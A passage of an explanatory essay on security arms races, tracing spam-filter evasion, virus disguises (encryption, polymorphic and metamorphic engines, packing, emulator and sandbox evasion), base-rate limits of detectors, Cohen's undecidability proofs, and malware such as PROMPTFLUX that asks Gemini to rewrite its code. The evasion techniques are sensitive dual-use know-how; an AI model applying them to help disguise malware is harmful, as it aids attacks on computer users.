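# Offence-defence arms races in computer security and what they imply for machine-learning detection

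## What an arms race in computer security is

Computer security is the work of protecting computers, and the data and services that depend on them, from people who want to misuse them. These attackers include virus writers, spammers, thieves of card numbers and operators of networks of hijacked machines. The defenders range from anti-virus companies to the engineer who repairs a web server. Each side has adapted to the other since the first viruses of the 1980s, and people in the field commonly call this an arms race. Nachenberg (1997) wrote in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* that many people had still thought computer viruses were an urban myth six years earlier, but that by November 1996 virus writers had produced more than 10,000 for the DOS operating system alone. He attributed part of the viruses' growing sophistication to anti-virus producers, whose better products drove virus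 writers to find better ways of hiding them.

Defenders have since come to use machine learning for much of their detection. A machine-learning program derives its rule from labelled examples instead of having a person write it. Biggio and Roli (2017) report in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on such programs, that the technique spread through security work because defenders hoped to catch attacks nobody had seen before. It did not end the arms race, because it has weaknesses of its own that skilled attackers exploit.

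### What the attacker knows and can do

No defence holds against an attacker who can do anything, so a careful defender starts by writing a threat model, which describes what the attacker can do. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a document for people who write internet standards, defines a threat model by the information, computing power and control that one assumes an attacker has. *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, gives an example. The usual model for internet protocols assumes that the computers at both ends of a conversation have not been compromised and that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between them. Designers must therefore expect an attacker to read and alter anything in transit. They make no general promise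 to protect a laptop that a thief already controls, though a good design can limit the damage.

For programs that recognise harmful inputs, Biggio and Roli split the threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal might be to slip one malicious file past a filter, or to make the filter so unreliable that its owner switches it off. Knowledge ranges from the "white box" case, where the attacker has the training data, the learning method and the trained program's parameters, to the "black box" case, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the verdicts. Biggio and Roli doubt that a black-box attacker ever knows nothing else about the program. Someone attacking a malware detector knows that it looks for malware, and needs some idea of which parts of a file it examines, because changing the other parts achieves nothing. Capability covers what the attacker can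 alter. Malicious code has to remain malicious after it is disguised, and this constraint is the defender's main advantage.

An adaptive attacker knows or can probe the defence, and designs the attack against it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) advises researchers to assume an adaptive attacker in most cases. It reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half had a threat model that was at least partly inadequate.

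### Move and countermove

In a computer security arms race, attackers and defenders each respond to the other's last move. An attacker who breaks into a thousand machines through one flaw that nobody repairs is not in an arms race, because the defenders have not responded. Biology has a similar concept. *Arms races between and within species*, by Dawkins and Krebs, describes how an adaptation in a predator changes the selection pressure on its prey, which may then evolve a counter-adaptation that changes the pressure on the predator. If this continues, the result may be runaway escalation.

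Spam is a good example, and Biggio and Roli trace its history step by step. Filters looked for words typical of spam, so spammers misspelled those words and added innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting the whole message in an image, which text filters could not read. When image spam surged in 2006 and 2007, defenders stored fingerprints of known spam images and extracted the text from suspicious ones. Spammers then added random noise to the images, similar to the distortion in CAPTCHAs. Defenders next trained classifiers to detect such images from their low-level visual features. Image spam declined after that, though Biggio and Roli do not show that the last filter caused the decline. Spammers moved on to other tricks.

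Almost all of these moves make sense only as responses to the other side. A spammer, for example, has little reason to turn a sentence into a noisy picture unless a filter is checking the text.

### Three things to fight over

The phrase "arms race" covers contests over quite different things. In detection, the two sides fight over a rule that tells harmful inputs from harmless ones. A detector, such as a spam filter, is a program that labels an input (a file, a message, an image) as harmful or harmless. The oldest kind of rule is the signature, a byte sequence that occurs in every copy of one virus and, ideally, in no harmless program. A defender who tightens the rule to catch more attacks will sooner or later block harmless inputs too. The attacker can change nearly anything about the input as long as it still does its harm.

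A protocol is a fixed, published set of rules by which two computers exchange messages, for instance to agree on a secret key. It does not have to sort ambiguous inputs. The design is secure only if it withstands every attacker that its threat model allows, and a flaw exposes everyone who uses the protocol. Defenders usually respond by amending or replacing the design, which is slow, but the new design need not have the old weakness.

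The remaining object is the stock of flaws in a program. Large programs contain mistakes that attackers can exploit, and each side tries to find them first. Each repair removes a flaw, but each new version of the program may add others. How the race goes depends on whether the stock runs low. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) assumes that people discover flaws in a given piece of software at a roughly constant rate, as one would expect if repairs barely reduced the number left. An attack may involve several of these objects at once, as when a virus enters through a flaw and then has to get past a detector. It still helps to keep them apart, because success in one contest is little evidence of success in the others.

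### How a race can end

Dawkins and Krebs list several possible outcomes for biological arms races. One lineage may drive the other extinct, or reach its own optimum and so keep the other from reaching one. Both may reach a local optimum together, as Dawkins and Krebs suggest flowers and bees have done. Or the race may cycle without reaching a stable end. The rough counterparts in security are a settled contest, where one side gains a lasting lead; a balanced one, where both sides keep spending and losses stay steady; and a cycling one, where the lead keeps changing hands.

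*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), one of the earliest studies of the subject, explains why neither side is likely to win permanently. Someone can write a check that catches any particular virus, and someone can write a virus that evades any particular check. For example, a program can stop a virus that begins with the line 1234567 by refusing to run any file with that first line, but the attacker can then shorten the line to 123456. Cohen thought that viruses and defences might coexist in a balance, with each virus damaging only some systems and each defence stopping only some viruses. He added that both sides benefit from variety, since there could be an ultimate virus or an ultimate defence if all viruses and all defences were identical. Because programs can evolve, he expected balances to shift, and he considered the eventual result unclear in all but the simplest circumstances.

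An arms race can be stable in two senses. In game theory, it is stable when the strategies have stopped changing because they are at an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the other sense, the level of loss holds steady while the strategies keep changing. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it can no longer serve its real users, in this second way. Attackers drop tactics that fail and adapt those that work, and defenders adapt in turn, yet the number of attacks and their spread of sizes barely change over time. Biologists call this a Red Queen dynamic, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place.

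The answer can also depend on the scale considered. O'Reilly and colleagues plot the size of Mirai, a network of hijacked machines, which grows before an attack, collapses as defenders repel it, and then regrows. In Mirai alone, the lead seems to change hands, but across all such networks together the two sides look balanced. The evidence concerns the number and volume of attacks, though, and the damage could change even if the number stayed steady.

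### Waiting for the attack, or attacking first

Biggio and Roli distinguish between reactive and proactive defence. In the reactive cycle, the attacker studies the defence and crafts an attack, the defender studies the attack and builds a countermeasure, and the cycle repeats. The weakness of this approach is that the first use of every new attack succeeds. In the proactive cycle, before releasing the system, the designer simulates the attacks that a threat model allows, adds countermeasures where they seem worthwhile, and repeats the process until satisfied.

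The case for the proactive habit rests largely on the fact that the attacker moves last. Once a company has shipped a detector, it stays the same until the next update, and the attacker can practise on it in private. Moni, Salahudeen and Somayaji (2014), in *The Malware Author Testing Challenge*, point out that attackers regularly run their malware against anti-malware products to see if it is caught, and that the makers cannot prevent this because a product has to be widely available to sell. A high score on last year's malware is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch malware whose author has tested it against that detector.

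Researchers can make the same mistake when they attack their own detectors. Biggio and Roli recount how Šrndić and Laskov built a learned detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 and then tried to evade it. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a version that used a complicated, non-linear rule. They credited the rule's complexity, but the success rate was low because their attack was suited to simpler detectors, which add up weighted pieces of evidence. After Biggio and colleagues devised a method for attacking non-linear rules, Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that non-linear PDF detectors were also vulnerable.

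However, reacting is not always the worse choice. Barth and colleagues analysed a model in which a company's security chief divides a fixed budget among the routes into its systems. Spending more on a route raises the attacker's cost of using it, and the attacker earns a reward for each machine captured. In each round, the defender allocates the budget, the attacker sees the allocation and picks a route, and the defender then learns which route the attacker picked. The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the system and gradually shifts money towards the routes that attackers have used.

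Barth and colleagues measured success by the attacker's return, the reward divided by the cost. They proved that, over enough rounds, the return against this learning defender gets arbitrarily close to the return against the best fixed budget, even one set with complete knowledge of the system. A reactive defender also spends nothing on attacks that never come. Overreacting, however, does fail. In one example, a web server stands in front of a database, and splitting the budget evenly holds the attacker's return to 1. Moving the whole budget to the web server lets the return rise to 5, and moving it all to the database lets the attacker take the web server at no cost.

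The proof depends on two conditions: no single attack may be catastrophic, and the defender must be able to move money around without penalty. A spam filter meets both reasonably well, since one unwanted message does little harm and retraining is routine, but the control system of a power station does not. The theorem also compares reactive defence only with a defence that stays fixed or is revised a set number of times, so it does not show that defenders can stop looking ahead. Biggio and Roli themselves accept that reactive measures, such as frequent retraining on newly collected attacks, can be more effective in some applications.

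### How often an alarm is right

Even before the attacker adapts, a defender who uses a detector faces a trade-off between missing attacks and raising false alarms. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Many detectors compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which the operator can set. Lowering the threshold increases both rates. If it is low enough, the detector flags every input, which makes it useless despite its perfect detection rate.

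When an alarm goes off, the operator most wants to know whether it is genuine. These two numbers aren't enough to work that out, because the answer also depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful inputs are. People tend to ignore it. Axelsson illustrates this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

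The same sum works for files. Suppose that 1 file in 10,000 is malicious and that a detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. Among a million files, 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless files, or 9,999. Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are right, which is just under 1%. In general, with base rate $b$, detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$, Bayes' theorem gives

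$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

When $b$ is tiny, the term with $f$ swamps the rest. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% in the example leaves the share of correct alarms at about 1%, whereas lowering the false-positive rate changes it completely:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million files | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
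|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 99 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 99 | about 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 99 | about 91% |

A change in the base rate has the same effect. Arp and colleagues consider a detector with the same 99% true-positive rate and 1% false-positive rate where there is one harmful input for every hundred harmless ones. It raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. The same program may therefore be tolerable on a stream of suspicious attachments but unusable on every file in a company. In a survey by Arp and colleagues, 77% of the researchers who responded agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in security papers.

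Axelsson's own concern was software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose machines log 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 events if two-thirds of its alarms were to be right. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, that share falls to about 58%. At one false alarm per thousand events it drops to around 2%, and he remarks that by then nobody will care when the alarm goes off. He assumed the figures for the office and had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

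Attackers can exploit the fatigue that false alarms cause. Axelsson repeats old advice about burglar alarms, which is to break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Attackers can also exploit the detection threshold. A defender who lowers it to catch a newly disguised virus raises the risk of a false alarm on every harmless file, while the virus writer only has to make one more disguise. Cohen foresaw this when he wrote that an attacker who knows the threshold can build a virus to stay within it, and that the two sides could go back and forth this way. He still thought the threshold had some use, because a virus that has to keep its suspicious requests rare enough to pass unnoticed also spreads more slowly.

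## How viruses and anti-virus software changed each other

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs, or into the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. When someone opened a program infected with an early virus, the virus ran first, infected more files and then let the program run normally, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. Some viruses also carried a payload, which is code that does something other than spread the virus, such as deleting files or displaying a message.

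### Searching for a fixed string

The first viruses were easy to catch because they made exact copies of themselves. According to Nachenberg, who worked for the anti-virus company Symantec, a researcher took a new virus apart, picked a signature and added it to a list. The scanner then read every executable file on the computer from beginning to end and reported any that contained a listed signature.

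Signature scanning worked well until the list of signatures grew. Searching hundreds of kilobytes for hundreds of signatures took a long time on a 4.77-megahertz computer. Researchers noticed that almost all viruses were shorter than 4 kilobytes and that most sat at the very beginning or end of the file, so they rewrote their scanners to read only those parts, less than 8 kilobytes per file.

Anti-virus developers saved more time by looking at the entry point, the place in a program where the computer starts executing instructions. Nachenberg explains this with a notepad that lists the steps for sending a fax: insert the document, dial the number, press the send button, wait, and finish. A virus adds its own instructions on lines 6 to 8, copies the original first step to line 9, and replaces line 1 with "Skip to step 6". Anyone who follows the list now carries out the virus's instructions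 before inserting the document. An entry-point scanner also starts at line 1 and follows the skip, then searches for signatures only where it lands.

Both shortcuts relied on habits that virus writers could drop. *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007) describes later viruses that take control partway through the host program's run, or only when it ends, so a scanner that looks only near the entry point misses them.

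### Encryption and the short signature

Virus writers first responded to signatures by encrypting their code. According to Beaucamps, the first virus to do this was Cascade, in 1988. An encrypted virus consists of an encrypted body and a short routine that decrypts it when the program runs. Most encrypted viruses choose a new key for each infection, so the body looks different every time. Anyone who examines the file closely can decrypt the body, because the key travels with the virus, but the encryption only has to defeat a search for a fixed string.

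In Nachenberg's notepad example, the virus shifts every letter of its instructions forward by one place in the alphabet, so "VIRUS" becomes "WJSVT". Line 6 is an instruction to shift each letter back by one before reading on. In the next infection the shift is two places, "VIRUS" becomes "XKTWU", and line 6 changes to match. A scanner that searches for "VIRUS" finds neither copy.

However, line 6 is almost the same in both copies, and real decryption routines also changed little from copy to copy. Researchers therefore took their signatures from the routine instead of the body. Most routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was often enough to recognise the virus. But signatures this short were more likely than longer ones to turn up in harmless programs. The scanner could also detect an infection but name the wrong virus, which matters because removing a virus requires knowing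 exactly which one it is.

To solve this, researchers added a second check, called x-raying. When a scanner found a suspicious routine, it tried to undo a few simple kinds of encryption and looked for the virus underneath. In the notepad example, there are only 25 possible shifts, so a scanner could try them all and check whether "VIRUS" appears. Nachenberg reports that this often worked because a high percentage of encrypted viruses used weak schemes. X-raying reduced false alarms without requiring a longer signature, and it added little scanning time because it ran only on files that had already matched.

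### Mutation engines

The decryption routine was now the only part of the virus that stayed the same, so virus writers began to vary it. Changing bytes at random would usually crash the host program and alert the user, so one early approach was to build the routine from interchangeable pieces. The University of Virginia lecture slides *anti-anti-virus 2* give the example of W95/Memorial, a virus with 96 possible decryption routines. A scanner can handle this much variation by adding 96 patterns to its list.

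A polymorphic virus carries a mutation engine, a program that writes new decryption routines. When the virus infects a file, the engine produces a routine that does the same job as the last one but uses a different sequence of instructions, along with a matching encryption routine. The virus encrypts a copy of itself, including the engine, and attaches the copy and the new decryption routine to the file. Nachenberg writes that some engines could produce billions of billions of billions of routines, so no list of signatures could cover them.

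Beaucamps dates the first polymorphic viruses, Mark Washburn's Chameleon family, to 1990. Nachenberg's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) dates the first widespread infections to 1991 and attributes them to Tequila and Maltese Amoeba. In 1992 Dark Avenger, the pseudonymous writer of Maltese Amoeba, gave other virus writers his Mutation Engine with instructions for using it, so people who could not have written an engine could release polymorphic viruses.

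Researchers at first wrote a separate detection program for each polymorphic virus, which looked for the kinds of instructions that the virus's mutation engine produced. Each program could take days or months to write. The programs also raised false alarms and misidentified viruses, because different viruses shared an engine, different engines produced similar routines, and some of the routines resembled legitimate code. Polymorphic viruses made up about 5% of the more than 8,000 viruses known in 1996, and Symantec's researchers counted only 20 in circulation in the middle of that year, up from 16 a year earlier. Many anti-virus companies could not spare the engineers to analyse so few viruses, although two of them, One Half and Natas, were among the 20 most common viruses in a 1996 survey by the National Computer Security Association.

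### Generic decryption

The way out came from something that every polymorphic virus of the time had in common. It had to decrypt itself before it could do anything, and the body that emerged was identical in every copy. Anti-virus companies therefore built scanners that let the virus decrypt itself in a safe place. Nachenberg calls this generic decryption, and it works as follows:

1. The scanner loads the suspect program into an emulator, a simulated computer made of software. Nothing the program does there can damage the real machine.
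2. The emulator executes the program from its entry point. If a polymorphic virus is present, its decryption routine usually starts at once and writes the decrypted body into the simulated memory.
3. At regular intervals, a signature scanner searches the parts of the simulated memory that the program has changed.
4. Meanwhile, an emulation control module decides whether to continue or give up.
5. If the signature scanner finds a match, it reports exactly which virus it has found. If the control module gives up first, the file passes as clean.

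On the notepad, the emulator executes line 6 and the word "VIRUS" reappears, whatever the shift. A more complicated cipher or a better-hidden key does not help the virus, because the virus supplies the key and does the decrypting. False alarms also fall, because the scanner can again use signatures from the body and no longer has to rely on a routine that might belong to a harmless program.

Nachenberg says that generic decryption cut the time needed to add a new polymorphic virus to a scanner from days or months to minutes or hours, while virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine. These are his own estimates for a technique that his company sold, but they describe a real reversal, since a new engine now took its author far longer to write than defenders needed to counter it. Beaucamps credits the idea to Eugene Kaspersky in 1992. By the start of 1997, several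 companies had built the technique into their scanners, and Nachenberg judged polymorphic viruses to be under control, though he thought the wider war against viruses was far from won.

### How long to keep looking

The weak point of generic decryption is the emulation control module, which determines how long to run each program while looking for a known virus. Most users have no infected files, and a clean program never produces a match, so the scanner needs another rule for when to stop. Running each file for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus but make the scanner too slow to use. Running only fifteen instructions per file would be fast, but a virus could evade detection by starting with instructions that do nothing. Nachenberg compares this to the halting problem; Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will ever finish.

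One answer was heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding when to examine a file for longer. A normal program generally uses the results of its calculations, whereas a polymorphic virus may do arithmetic only to look normal and then discard the results. A scanner that detects this continues the emulation. Heuristics need constant upkeep, though. In Nachenberg's example, a set of rules tuned to detect 500 viruses may miss 10 of them after it is changed to catch 5 new ones, so each change requires extensive testing. Virus writers also kept making their viruses look more like clean programs, and as the rules multiplied, almost any program could trigger the longer examination.

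Symantec's alternative, called Striker, replaced the general rules with a profile of each known polymorphic virus and mutation engine. Suppose virus 1 shows behaviours A, B and C, virus 2 shows A, B and D, and virus 3 shows B, D and E. If a program in the emulator shows A, the scanner rules out virus 3, and if it then shows D, only virus 2 remains. When the program's behaviour no longer fits any profile, the scanner moves on to the next file. Researchers could add a profile without affecting the others, but only for a virus or engine they had already analysed. Nachenberg was presenting a new product and gave no measurements of its performance.

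He also predicted how virus writers would respond. A virus might decrypt itself only half the time, or wait for the user to press a certain key, which would never happen inside an emulator. It might use instructions specific to an old processor that the emulator did not simulate. Simulating every processor would mean running each file about 20 times, which would make the scanner too slow to use. In 2007 Beaucamps listed several such techniques as established practice, including viruses that waste time until the emulator stops or that randomly cancel their own decryption.

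Simple arithmetic shows why random behaviour is awkward for a scanner. Suppose that a virus decrypts itself in a share $p$ of runs. An emulator that runs the file once finds the virus with probability $p$, but a user who opens the program $n$ times sets the virus off at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a virus activates with probability $p = 0.1$ on each run, an emulator that runs it once catches it 10% of the time, while a user who opens the program 30 times has about a 96% chance of activating it. However, the virus spreads more slowly, and each infected file gives the scanner another chance to detect it. If the scanner checks ten infected files once each, it has about a 65% chance of finding the virus in at least one.

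Other viruses tried to detect whether they were running in an emulator, and the lecture slides from the University of Virginia give a countermeasure for each method. If a virus looks for hardware that exists only in simulated computers, the defender can make the emulator copy the devices of a real machine. If it times operations that run slowly in an emulator, the defender can give the emulator a false clock. If it uses unusual features that the emulator lacks, the defender has to add them. This last countermeasure is the most demanding, because the emulator must eventually imitate much of the operating system as well as the processor.

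### Viruses that rewrite their own bodies

Generic decryption relies on the decrypted body always being the same. Metamorphic viruses rewrite the entire body at each infection, so encryption becomes optional and decrypting the virus no longer reveals a fixed string.

Beaucamps dates the first example, the Tiny Mutation Compiler, to 1997. This virus carried its own source code and a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. When it ran, it inserted useless code into the source, rearranged the rest and compiled a new version of itself. Evol, which appeared in 2000, replaced some of its instructions with longer sequences that had the same effect, so it grew with each generation. Zmist, from the same year, scattered its decryption code among the host program's instructions, which made it hard to find and remove. MetaPHOR, released in 2002, could infect both Windows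 and Linux programs.

Metamorphism made signatures less useful but not useless. For instance, if a virus only changes which processor registers it uses, a researcher can write a pattern that allows for each alternative. Such patterns are harder to write and take longer to match, so researchers put more effort into emulation and into recognising suspicious behaviour.

The virus writers had to work hard too, because a program that reliably rewrites itself is difficult to build. Beaucamps noted in 2007 that few viruses used these techniques, and that those that did were often so buggy that defenders caught and stopped them easily. He still thought attackers had two lasting advantages. Anti-virus software must not monopolise the resources of the computer it protects, whereas attackers can use as much time and computing power as they like in advance. A well-made virus can also spread very widely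 within a few hours or a day, so anything that delays researchers' analysis helps the attacker.

### Packing

Most attackers did not need metamorphism because packers were a much easier way to disguise malware. A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and attaches a small routine that unpacks it in memory when it runs. Attackers can use an existing packer on nearly any program, and repacking the same malicious program with different settings produces a file that looks new.

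Defenders can't block all packed files, because software companies also use packers, for example to make programs smaller. Anti-virus software generally treats a packed file like a polymorphic virus and runs it in an emulator until it unpacks. A useful sign of unpacking is that the program jumps to instructions it has just written into memory. Many modern processors and operating systems stop a program from executing memory that it can also write to, unless it first requests permission. Some ordinary programs also have to request permission because they create machine code as they run, including those that run the JavaScript in web pages, so a request is only weak evidence of harm.

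Some malware runs for longer than a scanner on a user's computer can wait before it does anything suspicious. Companies therefore send suspicious files to a sandbox, an isolated and often simulated machine that runs each file for several minutes and records what it does. The user doesn't have to wait as long, but the sandbox also has to stop eventually. Malware writers responded with longer delays and more checks for simulated hardware. They could also test newly disguised malware against scanners before releasing it, and criminals later sold this testing as a service.

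### Watching behaviour and checking reputation

Behaviour monitoring watches a program while it runs on the user's own computer, so it doesn't have to decide when to stop. A program has to ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data over the network, and security software can intercept these requests. The monitor can stop a program that replaces hundreds of documents in turn with encrypted versions, even if nobody has seen that program before.

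The attacker then has to make the harmful actions look ordinary. He can do the damage slowly, which also limits it, or have a trusted program already on the computer do it. He can also attack the monitor. Nachenberg described Natas in 1996 as a virus designed to attack anti-virus software as well as evade it. The defender's main difficulty is that harmless programs do many of the same things. A backup program reads every document on the disk, and an installer changes system settings. The monitor can act only after suspicious behaviour has begun, so a few files may already be lost.

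Cloud reputation systems assess a file by its history on other customers' computers. The anti-virus program calculates a short fingerprint of the file and sends it to the company's servers, which hold records of how many customers have the file, when it first appeared and where it came from. A program that a million people have used for a year is probably safe, while one that has never been recorded before is suspicious. Polymorphism and packing therefore work against the attacker, because a file that is different for every victim never builds up a history.

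Judging programs by reputation also harms honest developers, since a small company's new program is just as unknown as a new virus. It also gave attackers a reason to exploit the reputation of software that people already trust. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) includes an example. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several popular software projects, including the security scanner Trivy. It used its access to plant a program that steals passwords and keys.

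### Malware that asks a language model for new code

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini, can write and rewrite computer code. In principle, malware could use one as a mutation engine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes an attempt to do this, a malicious script called PROMPTFLUX that the group found in June 2025. The script requests code from Gemini over the internet to help it avoid anti-virus software. One version prompted the model to rewrite the whole script every hour.

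Google's team concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's computer or network. In some samples the author had switched off the function that replaces the old code with the new, and a built-in limit restricted the number of requests to Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware.

The design also has weaknesses that older mutation engines did not have. A polymorphic virus carries its own engine, but PROMPTFLUX depends on an internet connection and on a service whose owner can cut off access. In the hourly version, the instructions to the model require every new script to keep the Gemini key, the original decoy program and the code that makes the next request. If the key and the instructions stay readable in each copy, a scanner can search for them as fixed strings.

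Other malware has used language models in real attacks for different purposes. PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state hacking group APT28 used against Ukraine, gets commands from a model and runs them to collect documents and information about the computer. The program does not rewrite itself, but the commands do not appear in its file, where a scanner might look for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group called PROMPTSTEAL the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation.

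HONESTCUE, malware discovered in September 2025, came closer to self-modification. It requests the code for its second stage from Gemini and compiles it in memory, so that none of it reaches the disk. The second stage then downloads and starts another malicious program. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a single account had uploaded the samples to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many anti-virus products. The team suspected that one person or a small group was testing a proof of concept. The team had seen no AI-enabled malware technique that fundamentally changed the threat.

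By May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group still described AI-aided disguises as often experimental. The malware it found in use against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, used simpler ones. The attackers appear to have had a model write large amounts of harmless code, which they mixed with the malicious code to make the whole look innocent. LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether daylight saving time is in force. CANFAIL contains comments, apparently left by the model, which explain that certain blocks of code do nothing. This is an old kind of padding that has become easier to produce. Because the model writes it before the attack, the disguise does not change by itself from one victim to the next.

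None of these reports shows malware evading defences in a real attack by using a language model to rewrite itself. However, Google sees requests to its own model most clearly, and would find it harder to spot malware that used a model on the attacker's own servers. Attackers' wider use of AI is also growing quickly. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (September 2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours. Google's team had still not seen a fully autonomous attack in the field, and it named the cost of access to good models as one of the main barriers. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, said most attackers were still exploiting known, unrepaired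 flaws, only faster and on a larger scale.

### What each move cost

The table lists the main moves in roughly the order they appeared, though many overlapped and most remain in use.

| Attacker's move | Defender's countermove | Cost to the attacker | Cost to the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach exact copies | Search for a signature | One signature exposes every copy | Analysing each new virus; slow scans |
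| Encrypt the body with a new key each time | Search for the decryption routine, then x-ray | Writing a short extra routine | Short signatures and more false alarms |
| Write a new decryption routine each time | Generic decryption | Weeks or months to build an engine, far less to reuse one | Building an emulator; running clean files in it |
| Stall the emulator, or decrypt only sometimes | Heuristics, profiles, a more faithful emulator | Slower spread | Slower scans and constant retesting |
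| Rewrite the whole body | Flexible patterns, behaviour analysis | Very hard to write without bugs | Patterns that take longer to write and match |
| Pack the program | Run it until it unpacks; sandboxes | Almost nothing | Imitating much of an operating system |
| Give each victim a different file | Cloud reputation | A need to borrow or steal trust | Warnings about new but harmless programs |
| Imitate ordinary activity | Behaviour monitoring | Slower or more limited harm | False alarms; some damage before the alarm |
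| Ask a language model for new code | Cut off access; watch behaviour | A network connection and access to a model | Policing the use of the model |

The lead in the contest over appearance changed hands every few years. Virus writers introduced encryption in 1988 and polymorphism in 1990, defenders responded with emulation from 1992, and virus writers turned to metamorphism in 1997. This is the cycling pattern, although the defenders kept part of each gain. A scanner that can emulate a program still catches the older polymorphic viruses, so evading it is more difficult than before. Packing weakened this effect because it gave attackers an easy disguise that they could apply repeatedly.

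A virus has to run in order to do harm. An encrypted virus must decrypt itself, a packed program must unpack itself, and a program that steals or destroys files must at some point open them through the operating system. Attackers can change almost everything about how a file looks, but they can't remove these steps without giving up the attack, so defenders have gradually moved from examining what a program looks like to examining what it does. They must still decide whether a program that has just opened every document on the disk is stealing the documents or backing them up.

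## Why no virus detector can be perfect

Defenders improved their detectors by examining what a program does instead of what it looks like, but no further improvement can produce a detector that is always right. Cohen proved this in 1984. In *Computer Viruses* (1987), the journal version of that work, he defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. The definition does not mention harm, so a useful program can be a virus. One of his examples asks the user's permission, compresses other programs to save disk space, and attaches itself to them so that it can decompress them when they run.

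### A program that contradicts its detector

A perfect detector would accept any program as input, always finish, and return "virus" for every virus and "not a virus" for everything else. Suppose that someone has written one and called it D. Someone else can then write this program, which runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

```
program contrary:
    if D(contrary) = "virus":
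        stop
    else:
        infect another program
```

Suppose a program runs a virus detector, D, on itself. If D returns "virus", the program stops without infecting anything, so it is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", the program infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong either way, and if it never returns an answer, it has also failed. The argument assumes nothing about how D works, so it applies to every possible detector. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, which means that no program can give the correct answer for every input.

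Evans reaches the same result from Turing's halting problem in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Evans takes any program, redirects everything it writes to a temporary copy of the files in case it already contains a virus, and adds a final step that infects a real file. The new program infects something only if the original finishes, so a perfect virus detector could be used to work out whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem extends this result to almost any other interesting fact about what a program does.

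Running the suspect program does not solve the problem, because some programs infect others only when they receive certain inputs. Cohen's example is a compiler, which counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does this depends on the source code it receives, so predicting its behaviour requires judging that code by its appearance, which the first proof shows cannot be done perfectly.

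### Two versions of one virus

Anti-virus researchers usually have a sample of a virus and want to know whether a new file is another version of it. Cohen showed that no program can always decide whether two versions are equivalent. He imagined a virus that evolves into either of two forms, P1 and P2. They are identical except for one line, which runs a supposedly perfect equivalence checker, E:

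```
in P1:  if E(P1, P2) = "equivalent": print 1
in P2:  if E(P1, P2) = "equivalent": print 0
```

If E returns "equivalent", the two programs print different digits, so they are not equivalent. If it returns "different", neither prints anything and they behave identically. However, P1 and P2 are both viruses, and they spread in the same way whatever they print. A scanner doesn't have to tell them apart, so this theorem rules out a degree of precision that anti-virus software usually doesn't need.

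### A virus with no exact detector

*An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) showed that some viruses have no exact detector, even after researchers have caught them. Cohen's first theorem had left that question open. Chess and White defined a virus as a viral set, the largest possible group of programs in which every member eventually produces every other member, directly or through intermediate copies. A virus that copies itself exactly is a set with one member, and a polymorphic virus is a larger set. An algorithm detects a virus if it always finishes and returns "true" for the members of the set and for nothing else.

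Every copy of the virus W contains a slot that holds a small program. When a copy runs, it runs the program in the slot with the copy's own code as input. If the program returns "true", the copy stops. Otherwise, the copy replaces the program in the slot with a randomly generated one and spreads. In the first copy, the slot holds a program that always returns "false".

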